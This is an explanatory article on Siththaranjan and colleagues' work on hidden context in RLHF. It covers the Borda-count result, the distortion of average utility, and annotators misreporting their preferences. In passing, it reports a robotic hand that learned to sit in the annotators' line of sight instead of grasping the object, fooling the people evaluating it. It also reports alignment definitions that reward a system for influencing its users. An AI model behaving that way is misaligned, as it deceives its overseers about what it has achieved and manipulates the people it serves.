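# Anand Siththaranjan on hidden context and distributional preference learning in RLHF

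## Who is Anand Siththaranjan, and what is hidden context?

Anand Siththaranjan researches game theory and artificial intelligence, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ask what a system learns from RLHF when those judgements depend on things it never sees, which they call hidden context. Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw, both at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed equally to the paper; Dylan Hadfield-Menell works at MIT. They presented an earlier version, *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, and the final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

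Siththaranjan studied computer science at Berkeley and began a doctorate there in 2021 under Stuart Russell, a prominent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want), and Claire Tomlin, who runs a laboratory for control systems. Siththaranjan's CV lists a second doctorate, in economics at Stanford, beginning in 2025. Siththaranjan's interests span both fields. A personal homepage lists game theory as the main one, with a focus on communication and market design, and several of the working papers are on kidney exchange, the problem of matching donors to patients. Siththaranjan began working on human feedback in the summer of 2022 as a fellow at PIBBSS, a twelve-week programme that brought together alignment researchers and 20 fellows from fields such as economics, neuroscience and philosophy. There, Siththaranjan worked with Hadfield-Menell on the limits of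 learning rewards from human feedback.

Siththaranjan also co-authored two other alignment papers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey with 32 authors, sorts the method's problems into those that better practice could fix and those that would need a different method. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. It compares eight definitions of an aligned system and finds that each one either rewards the system for influencing its users in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be very useful.

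### From comparisons to scores

RLHF has three steps. First, annotators pick the better answer from each of many pairs written by a language model. Next, developers fit a reward model to these choices, a second model that gives each answer a score meant to predict how much people prefer it. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Annotators usually supply only the comparisons, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than putting a number on either, so developers have to infer the scores from those choices.

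That inference rests on an assumption about how choices relate to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If u(a) is the utility of answer a, the chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

The chance that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between the two options' utilities. It is 50% when the utilities are equal, about 73% when the chosen option's utility is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Under this model, people can waver or make mistakes, but they all share one set of utilities.

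Developers do not know u, so they search for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Each comparison contributes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, and training lowers the average penalty. If there are only two answers and a wins 70% of the comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability is also 70%, which puts a's score ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If a won every time, no finite lead would be large enough. To handle such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small multiple of the sum of the squared scores to the average penalty, which guarantees exactly one best solution. They also assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so the faults they find are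 not due to a shortage of data or a weak neural network.

A lead of 0.85 can mean that every annotator leans slightly towards a and wavers from one occasion to the next, or that 70% of them always choose a and the other 30% always choose b. The fitted scores are the same in both cases.

### What counts as hidden context

To describe the second case, Siththaranjan and colleagues write utility as u(a, z). Here a stands for what the reward model sees, such as a question with its answer, and z for anything else that affects the annotator's choice. The value of z varies from one comparison to the next according to some probability distribution. Once z is fixed, so is the choice: the annotator takes whichever answer has the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The probability that shows up in the data is the average over z:

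p(a, b) = E_z[O(a, b, z)], where O is 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), 1/2 if they are equal, and 0 otherwise.

All the randomness now comes from z. The strength of the preference doesn't affect O, which equals 1 whether a is better by a hundredth of a point or by a hundred points. It does affect expected utility, E_z[u(a, z)], which averages the utilities themselves. The paper compares what a reward model learns with expected utility because the properties of expected utility are well understood, though it acknowledges that maximising it also has problems.

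Four kinds of situation fit this description. The paper's term for the first is partial observability, meaning that the annotator knows something the system does not. If people's preferences shift with the day of the week and nobody records the date, the date is part of z. (The same phrase has the opposite sense in the survey by Casper and colleagues, where it is the human who sees too little. Their example is a robotic hand trained on flat images, which learned to place itself in the annotators' line of sight instead of reaching for the object. Depth that the annotators could not see did not affect their choices, so it is not hidden context.)

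Developers may also pool comparisons that annotators made by different criteria. For example, an Anthropic dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The criterion is part of z unless the reward model receives it as an input.

Nearly every dataset combines the choices of many people, so z can also stand for the annotator who made the choice. Casper and colleagues cite three large projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard training treats the disagreement as noise, though some of it may reflect real differences in what people want.

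The hidden context z can also include an annotator's errors and inconsistency. Suppose each answer a has a true utility μ(a), and the annotator's impression of it is off by an independent, normally distributed error z(a) with variance 1, so that u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a). The difference between two such errors has variance 2, so a beats b with probability Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an old alternative to Bradley-Terry. The paper proves that when errors follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned ranking agrees with expected utility. The ranking can disagree with expected utility when the effect of z differs from answer to answer.

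### The Pell Grant example

The paper opens with an example of that troublesome kind. A company trains an AI assistant on customer feedback to help American high-school students apply to college. The feedback includes whether customers like to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else. The assistant therefore learns to leave the grant out, which helps the majority slightly but makes things much worse for the students who needed to know about it.

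The paper suggests 80% as a possible share of high-income users. As an illustration, suppose an answer without the grant information has a utility of 0 for everyone, and adding the information raises utility by 10 for each low-income user and lowers it by 1 for each high-income user. The answer with the information then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so users are better off with it on average. Yet it loses 80% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two answers scores it about 1.39 points lower. If the benefit to each low-income user were 1,000 instead of 10, the expected utility would rise to 199.2, but every comparison would come out the same, so the fitted scores would not change.

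The problem can arise even with a single evaluator. Casper and colleagues describe one for whom one kind of action is always worth 1. A second kind is worth 10 when the evaluator recognises its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worth 0 otherwise. The second kind is worth 4 on average but loses 60% of its comparisons with the first.

Training favors the answer most people prefer when there are only two to choose from. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule whose winner is not always the majority's choice.

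Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would help in principle. The mean of a set of ratings minimises the average squared error, so a model fitted that way to true utilities would recover the +1.2. But people calibrate ratings poorly, as Casper and colleagues point out, and two annotators are less likely to use a scale in the same way than to agree on a comparison. The sum also assumes that a poor student's 10 and a rich student's 1 are in the same units, so anyone who doubts that such gains are comparable will also doubt that the sum is the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

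### When a label is not a preference

Hidden context is a very broad concept that includes a student's family income, a developer's instructions and an annotator's tiredness. The paper concludes that preference learning nearly always involves some of it. A concept this broad may not distinguish between the things that matter.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this worry in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They write that researchers argue about how to combine annotators' preferences without first asking whether the annotators have any. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many respondents gave close to random answers when asked the same political question some months apart. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Other people do form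 a judgement, but on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people rated material from 0 to 100, so it bears on pairwise comparisons only indirectly. In the first, PRISM, they looked at pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person and found a gap of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). Forty-four of these cases involved exactly the same prompt and response. One person rated a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of these 44 inconsistent cases (57%) as non-attitudes. They count an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the material offers nothing to have a preference about, so their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is partly true by definition.

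In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The rate of inconsistency was higher, at 36% of 673 pairs of ratings, but these ratings covered only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, the authors judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps were warranted. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings still differed by more than 30 points.

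More troubling for RLHF, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

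Treating these inconsistencies as more noise in z only partly answers the objection. The definition of hidden context certainly applies when an identical greeting gets three different ratings, because something other than the text changed the rating. It fits less well when the wording of a prompt sways people. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100, and a differently worded request for the same thing 0. A reward model receives the wording as part of its input, so this influence is not hidden, and the model can learn it as though it were a fact about harm.

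Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the reply about noise. They accept that a rich enough statistical model could absorb the inconsistencies, but object that the different causes call for different remedies. A developer should discard or discount an answer with no opinion behind it, reword a question that people misread, and keep a real disagreement. The Pell Grant example supports this. Suppose there are no low-income users. Of the customers, 60% find the grant information a slight nuisance and choose against it, and the other 40% do not care and click at random. The information again wins 20% of the comparisons and loses 80%. The data are identical to those in the original example, but now nobody gains from the information, so leaving it out is right. The formula for u(a, z) can represent both situations, but it cannot be used to determine which one a developer is in, or whether a given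 z should count in the average.

Asking each user twice would tell these two apart. Every user would give the same answer the second time if income drives the choices, but about a fifth of all users would switch if 40% are clicking at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small subset of items, and note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets the same person seldom rates the same output twice. But repeating items won't show whether annotators interpret a question differently. One who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both answer consistently. Researchers would have to ask them what they thought the word meant, or compare how whole groups of annotators respond to the same items.

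## What does a reward model learn when annotators disagree?

When annotators disagree, standard training ranks answers by how often each one wins, on average, against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this average the Borda count, after an old voting rule. If A is the set of possible answers to a question and p(a, b) is the proportion of comparisons in which annotators prefer a to b, the Borda count of a is

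BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b).

The sum includes the comparison of a with itself, which counts as a tie, so p(a, a) = 1/2. Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Averaging these points instead of adding them changes the scale but not the order of the candidates.

The paper's central result, Theorem 3.1, is that the fitted scores û rank the answers by Borda count (BC), so û(a) > û(b) if and only if BC(a) > BC(b). The answer with the highest score is therefore the Borda winner, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards it.

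### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof is short, especially in the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field. At the best fit, no small change to any score can lower the average penalty, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to each score is zero. For the score of a, this condition is

Σ_b [σ(û(a) − û(b)) − p(a, b)] = 0,

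where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a difference in scores into the Bradley-Terry model's predicted chance of winning. Moving p(a, b) to the other side and dividing by the number of answers gives

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b σ(û(a) − û(b)).

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − û(b)) over all answers b. This function is the same for every answer and increases with t. Since BC(a) = f(û(a)), an answer with a higher score always has a higher Borda count. The small penalty on squared scores adds a positive multiple of t to f, so f still increases and the result holds.

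The last equation also shows that the model usually can't reproduce every pair's win rate, because ten answers form 45 pairs but have only ten scores. It reproduces each answer's average win rate instead.

Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. When every player meets every other player equally often, it implies that ranking players by fitted strength is the same as ranking them by wins. These authors assumed that the results came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the modern one in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues cite similar work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. Their own contribution was to apply the result to hidden context and work out what it means for RLHF.

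### Where the ranking departs from expected utility

With only two answers, the Borda winner is the one the majority prefers, which is how the Pell Grant information loses. With three, the ranking can go wrong even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair, as Proposition 3.3 shows. In its example, answer a is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, answer b is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, and answer c is always worth 2. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most comparisons favour the answer with the higher expected utility. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c. Although b loses to a 60% of the time, it ranks first because it beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time.

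Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these win rates, without the penalty on squared scores, puts a about 1.03 points above c and b about 1.17 points above c. The predictions are wrong for every pair, though each answer's average is right:

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

Reinforcement learning can magnify b's small lead of 0.15 points. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k·û), where û is the answer's learned score and k sets how hard developers push for high scores. If a and b start out equally likely and k is 20, b ends up about 20 times as likely as a.

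Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a synthetic problem in which each answer is a number a between 0 and 1, and z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The utility is a when a is below 0.8. When a is 0.8 or higher, the utility is 2az, which is either 0 or 2a. Expected utility is therefore a throughout, and the answer that maximizes it is 1.

The Borda count of an answer a is its average win rate against a random answer b, with the same z for both. An answer below 0.8 beats every answer beneath it, which is a fraction a of all answers. It also beats the top fifth in the half of cases where z = 0 and those answers are worth nothing, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its Borda count is therefore a + 0.1. An answer at 0.8 or above has a win rate of a when z = 1. When z = 0, it ties with the rest of the top fifth and loses to everything else, for a win rate of 0.1. Its Borda count is the average of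 the two, (a + 0.1)/2.

The Borda count thus climbs to 0.9 just below the threshold of 0.8, then drops to 0.45. It rises only to 0.55 at a = 1, the same count as the answer a = 0.45 receives. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on this problem, its scores closely followed the Borda count rather than expected utility, and answers just below 0.8 scored highest.

In both examples the Borda count favours the safer answer, but it does not always do so. If an answer is slightly better than its rival 90% of the time and disastrous the other 10%, it wins 90% of their comparisons, however bad the disaster is.

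### When comparisons are enough

Borda count and expected utility rank answers the same way under the random errors of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Theorem 3.2 gives more general conditions for this. Let ε(a) be the difference between the utility of answer a in a given context and its expected utility. These differences must be independent across answers and have the same distribution, and an answer with even slightly higher expected utility than another must win more than half of their comparisons. Suppose a has a higher expected utility than b. Then a wins at least as often as b against any third answer, because its noise has the same distribution and its expected utility is higher. It also wins more than half of its comparisons with b, so its Borda count must be higher.

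Differences in taste or income probably won't meet these conditions, because they affect one person's view of many answers at once, and some answers much more than others. In the three-answer example, the utility of a is either 4 above or 6 below its average, while the utility of c never changes.

Theorem 3.4 shows that no method which turns comparisons into a fixed set of scores can always recover the order of expected utilities, even with unlimited data. In the proof, answer a is always worth 0, and answer b is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so b is better by 1 on average. If b is instead worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, it is worse by 1 on average. In both cases each answer wins half the comparisons, so the method receives the same data, produces the same scores, and gets at least one case wrong.

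This example assumes that people always choose the answer with the higher utility. If they choose less consistently when the two answers have similar utility, their choices reveal something about how strongly they prefer one, but pooling choices across people can hide this. Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce the same overall win rates and still differ in which answer has the higher average utility, unless the probability of choosing an answer increases linearly with its utility advantage. Developers could learn more by recording who made each choice and asking the same person repeatedly, or by recording how long people take to decide, which can also indicate how strongly they feel.

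### Percentiles in place of utilities

Proposition 3.5 offers a more intuitive way to compare the Borda count with expected utility. Fix the context z, for example by picking one annotator, and let F_z(x) be the share of all answers that this annotator values at less than x, counting ties as half. Then

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))].

The Borda count replaces each utility with its percentile among the annotator's own utilities, then averages the percentiles. Suppose these utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising an answer's utility from 0 to 1 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising it from 2 to 10 moves it only from the 98th to nearly the 100th.

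Very strong preferences therefore count for less than they do in expected utility. This hurts the minority of students who badly need to hear about a grant, but it also protects everyone else from fanatics, which is the concern behind the paper's warning about extreme preferences. Multiplying all of one annotator's utilities by a thousand could let that person dominate the expected utilities, but it wouldn't change the percentiles.

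Percentiles retain some information about how strong a preference is, because people tend to place more answers between two options when they see a big difference between them. Suppose there are ten answers. A fifth of annotators rank x first and y last, and the rest rank y one place above x. Although y wins 80% of their direct comparisons, x is ahead by 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 place on average, so it has the higher Borda count. If x and y were the only answers, y would win. Whether a minority's strong preference changes which answer wins can therefore depend on which other answers developers include.

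Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, regard this dependence as a defect. In their example, two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Under the Borda count, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people put blue first. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue beats red by three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more favourably, saying that the Borda count picks widely acceptable compromises. In the colour example, nobody ranks red last. They add that critics have long complained that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones.

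Developers who prefer another voting rule can sometimes use it by training a model to predict p(a, b) for any two answers and applying the rule to the predictions. They could then change the rule later without retraining. An appendix to the paper examines which rules work this way. Among those that give points by rank, only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it do. For example, suppose two voters rank three answers b, a, c and c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly. If they instead rank them a, b, c and c, b, a, every pair still splits evenly, but a has gone from no first places to one. A rule that counts first places therefore can't be applied using only the pairwise proportions.

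Two other rules need only the proportions. The Copeland rule scores an answer by the number of majority contests it wins minus the number it loses, while maximin scores it by its worst contest. Copeland would choose blue in the colour example and a in the three-answer example. But it ignores the size of each majority, so with only two answers it would choose the one the majority prefers, however strongly the minority prefers the other.

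### How far the theorem reaches

Real projects depart from the theorem's assumptions of uniformly random pairs and unrestricted scores, and some do not train on annotators' individual choices.

A language model usually writes the answers, and it writes some kinds more often than others. As long as developers draw the two answers in a pair independently, the theorem still holds with a weighted Borda count, in which common answers count for more as opponents. The weighting can change the winner. In the three-answer example, b comes first when c makes up a third of the opponents, but a would come first if c made up less than a quarter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show more generally that training minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual win rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the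 data. The weights matter only when no set of scores fits every pair, in which case training gives up accuracy on rare pairs to gain it on common ones.

The problem is worse when developers choose the two answers together, such as by pairing strong answers with each other. Each answer's average then covers a different set of opponents, so the averages are no longer comparable. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) see no obvious way to extend the theorem to this case.

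Some developers collect several judgements of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict. A win rate of 60% then becomes 100%. An answer's average win rate becomes the share of contests it wins, so the reward model follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues note. The theorem still holds, but the labels no longer include the minority's judgements.

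Limits on the reward model itself can do more damage. With unrestricted scores, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score, because it does at least as well against every third answer. A restricted model can give the preferred answer the lower score. For example, a model's score might be a multiple of an answer's length, when everyone prefers a one-page answer to a two-page answer but likes a ten-page answer best. The ten-page answer's two wins involve much larger differences in length, so they dominate the fit, and the model learns to score longer answers higher, including two pages above one. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues proved such failures possible for models that add up weighted features of an answer, and that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models.

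Near-duplicate answers are another weakness, and language models produce many of them by rewording. In the three-answer example, adding an exact copy of a brings a and b level at 0.55, and adding a second copy puts a ahead by 0.54 to 0.52, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that ordinary reward learning is sensitive to duplicates in this way, and proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Their method keeps the scores stable if similar answers have similar win rates, but developers have to decide how to measure similarity.

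Copies can matter even without disagreement. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes. They showed that a company can gain by entering the same chatbot twice even if all users share the same underlying utilities, because each copy gets its own votes and another chance to rank higher by luck. This advantage disappears with unlimited votes, but the advantage due to disagreement remains.

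### How much average utility is lost

These examples show that RLHF can choose the wrong answer, but not how much utility users can lose as a result. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. A policy here is a language model's probability distribution over answers. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

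Their annotators have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose by individual Bradley-Terry models, so a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices. This assumption matters because under it, strong preferences produce reliable choices and weak ones produce near coin-flips. In the Pell Grant example, rescaled so that the largest gain is 1, the grant information would win about 51% of comparisons at β = 4.6, instead of 20%. If people always chose the answer with the higher utility, the Borda count's distortion would have no upper limit.

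Suppose first that nothing stops training from putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. The distortion of RLHF is then at most D², where

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

D is close to β/2 for large β. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the worst case for RLHF is always greater than D, and is at least about β when β is large. They suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of β, since a person would then choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives D ≈ 2.34 and D² ≈ 5.5, so in the worst case users would get between 18% and 43% of the best possible average utility.

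An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of exactly D, and no method can guarantee less if each user contributes only one comparison. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy, and it doesn't use scores. If one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning chooses it, so it would pick blue in the colour example. If the majorities form a cycle, where one answer beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, it spreads its probability over several answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

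In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, the reference policy. Nash learning still keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close, but RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c, in which c is very common in the comparison data but the reference policy almost never produces it. Most users like c best, get a little value from a and get none from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c, and because of the minority, b wins slightly more of these than a does. So b gets a higher score than a. Since training cannot move far enough from the reference policy to produce c, it shifts almost all the probability to b, though a is far better on average. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with β. When developers draw the two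 answers in a pair together rather than independently, the distortion can be unlimited for any β.

A 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the comparison data and the distribution the reference policy produces. When the two match, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps the scores grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Developers come close to a match if they collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train, but can be far from one if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

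## Can annotators gain by misreporting their preferences?

In theory, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues reason that a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count shares that rule's weaknesses, and voters under the Borda count can sometimes get a better result by ranking candidates dishonestly. They deduce this from voting theory in a few lines and report no experiment on misreporting.

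Suppose three annotators rank three answers a, b, c and two rank them b, a, c. With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, a beats b 8 to 7. If the two annotators report b, c, a instead, b wins 7 to 6.

RLHF annotators compare pairs instead of submitting rankings, but they can misreport in the same way. The two annotators lie only when they compare a and c, choosing c although they prefer a. This leaves b's points unchanged but moves points from its rival a to c, which is too far behind to win. If a and b were the only answers, lying could only hurt the two annotators.

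The trick can also backfire. Suppose three annotators rank a, b, c, three rank b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. If everyone is honest, a gets 10 points, b 9 and c 2. If b's three supporters move a to last place, b beats a by 9 to 7. But if a's supporters also move b to last place, c wins with 8 points to a's 7 and b's 6, even though six of the seven annotators like c least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Dummett (1998) for the incentive to misreport, but that article, *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, is about adding an option that every voter ranks just below the manipulator's favourite. In the five-person example, if an answer is added that everyone ranks immediately below b, and the ranks earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, b now beats a by 12 to 11 even though nobody has misreported a preference. Dummett thought this trick was "not greatly to be feared", though it did reveal a defect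 in the rule.

*Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* also supports the claim about misreporting. In it, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi examine how far voters' preferences must be restricted so that no one can gain by lying. If every option comes first in at least one allowed ranking, the Borda count prevents such gains under every tie-breaking rule only if the allowed rankings are the rotations of one ranking, such as abc, bca and cab. With ten answers, that allows ten of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

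Switching to another voting rule would not remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance and allow any of three or more options to win. Under every such rule, either one voter always decides the winner or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

But lying can also improve the result. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) simulated elections with 201 voters and three candidates. Voters had imperfect information about one another and lied when the expected gain outweighed the risk. The candidate with the highest total utility won more often than when everyone was honest. People lie more readily when they care a lot about the result, so their lies reflect how strong their preferences are, which honest rankings leave out.

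The Pell Grant example shows how this could help. Suppose there are ten answers, and the 20% of users with low incomes rank the answer with grant information first and the one without it second. The other 80% rank the answer without it one place above the grant answer. The grant answer is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 places behind on average, so it loses. If the low-income users falsely rank the answer without grant information last, the grant answer leads by 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 = 1 place on average. The majority could retaliate, but has less reason to take the risk. Lehtinen's other simulations gave similar results for most common voting rules, so this argument doesn't favor the Borda count in particular.

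### How much harm one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models dishonest annotators in more detail. Each of k annotators compares n fixed pairs of answers. An annotator's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and an honest annotator chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with those utilities. A dishonest annotator chooses as if they had different weights, hoping to change what the trained model does. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain this way, whatever the others report.

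They show that two existing methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. Unlike standard RLHF, both estimate different people's utilities separately before combining them. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises total utility, with a margin for uncertainty, while MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of whoever is worst off.

Their example for the first method has two annotators and two features. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. The total utility is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method picks a if both report honestly, which is worth 0.5 to annotator 1. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then picks b, which is worth 0.75 to annotator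 1 and nothing to annotator 2.

In the worst case, one annotator who lies can destroy almost all the value that annotators would otherwise get from the chosen answer. Suppose every annotator but one likes answer a. The remaining annotator gets nothing from a and a tiny benefit from answer b, which also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If this annotator claims to care about that feature as strongly as the model allows, the method picks b.

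This example relies on adding up the strengths of people's preferences. The others' preferences in it are also so weak that together they only match the strongest preference one person can report. Standard RLHF is less exposed to such exaggeration because the Borda count averages percentiles. An annotator who supplies one in k of the comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, can't change any answer's Borda count by more than 1/k.

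Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method, meaning one under which annotators never gain by lying, can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses an extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to randomized voting rules. Under this extension, a rule is strategyproof only if it randomly mixes rules that follow one fixed voter's preferences with rules that only choose between two fixed options.

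To see what is lost, suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them. The shared choice gives a total utility of nearly 100, but choosing any one annotator's favourite gives about 1. A rule limited to two fixed options will probably exclude the shared choice if there are many other answers.

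### Using medians to discourage lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie and add an assumption that rules out the hardest cases. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons, along with the range of weights that the data leave plausible.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
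3. Choose the policy whose utility is highest in the worst case over that range.

Exaggerated reports affect a median less than an average. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first annotator claims −200, the average drops to −39 but the median stays at 1. That annotator can move the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which moves it further from their true weight of −2.

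This result also assumes that the trained model can adjust each feature independently. The model then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one, so its behaviour depends only on the signs of the medians. If the reported weights were known exactly, nobody could gain by lying. But they have to be estimated, and an error can flip the sign of a median close to zero, so an annotator could gain slightly by lying. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), where κ is large if an annotator's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that training could produce. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit.

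Real features are often not independent. For example, an answer cannot be both as brief and as detailed as possible. The guarantee does not cover such trade-offs.

The method's loss of average utility also has an upper limit. One part of the limit is proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), again ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

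The first part is more doubtful. It relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. The lemma is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically, but it also covers lopsided distributions, for which it is false. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on the information is +1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many users there are, so the method would leave the information out, as ordinary RLHF does.

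### When honesty is the best policy

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues look for strategyproof rules in a different setting, where a model repeatedly chooses between two options with some randomness. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features and leave aside the problem of estimating them.

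One strategyproof approach is to hold a separate vote on each choice, counting only which option each person prefers. Exaggeration has no effect, and people can't gain by voting for an option they don't prefer. A special case is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person would want. Developers don't need to hold a lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same expected utility as the lottery would, or come arbitrarily close.

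But random dictatorship can waste a lot of utility. In the Pell Grant example, it would include the information 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.24 instead of the possible 1.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no upper limit. They also simulated the method using preferences fitted to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The loss was limited in all four datasets, none of which had a small group with a very strong preference and nearly everyone else weakly preferring the opposite.

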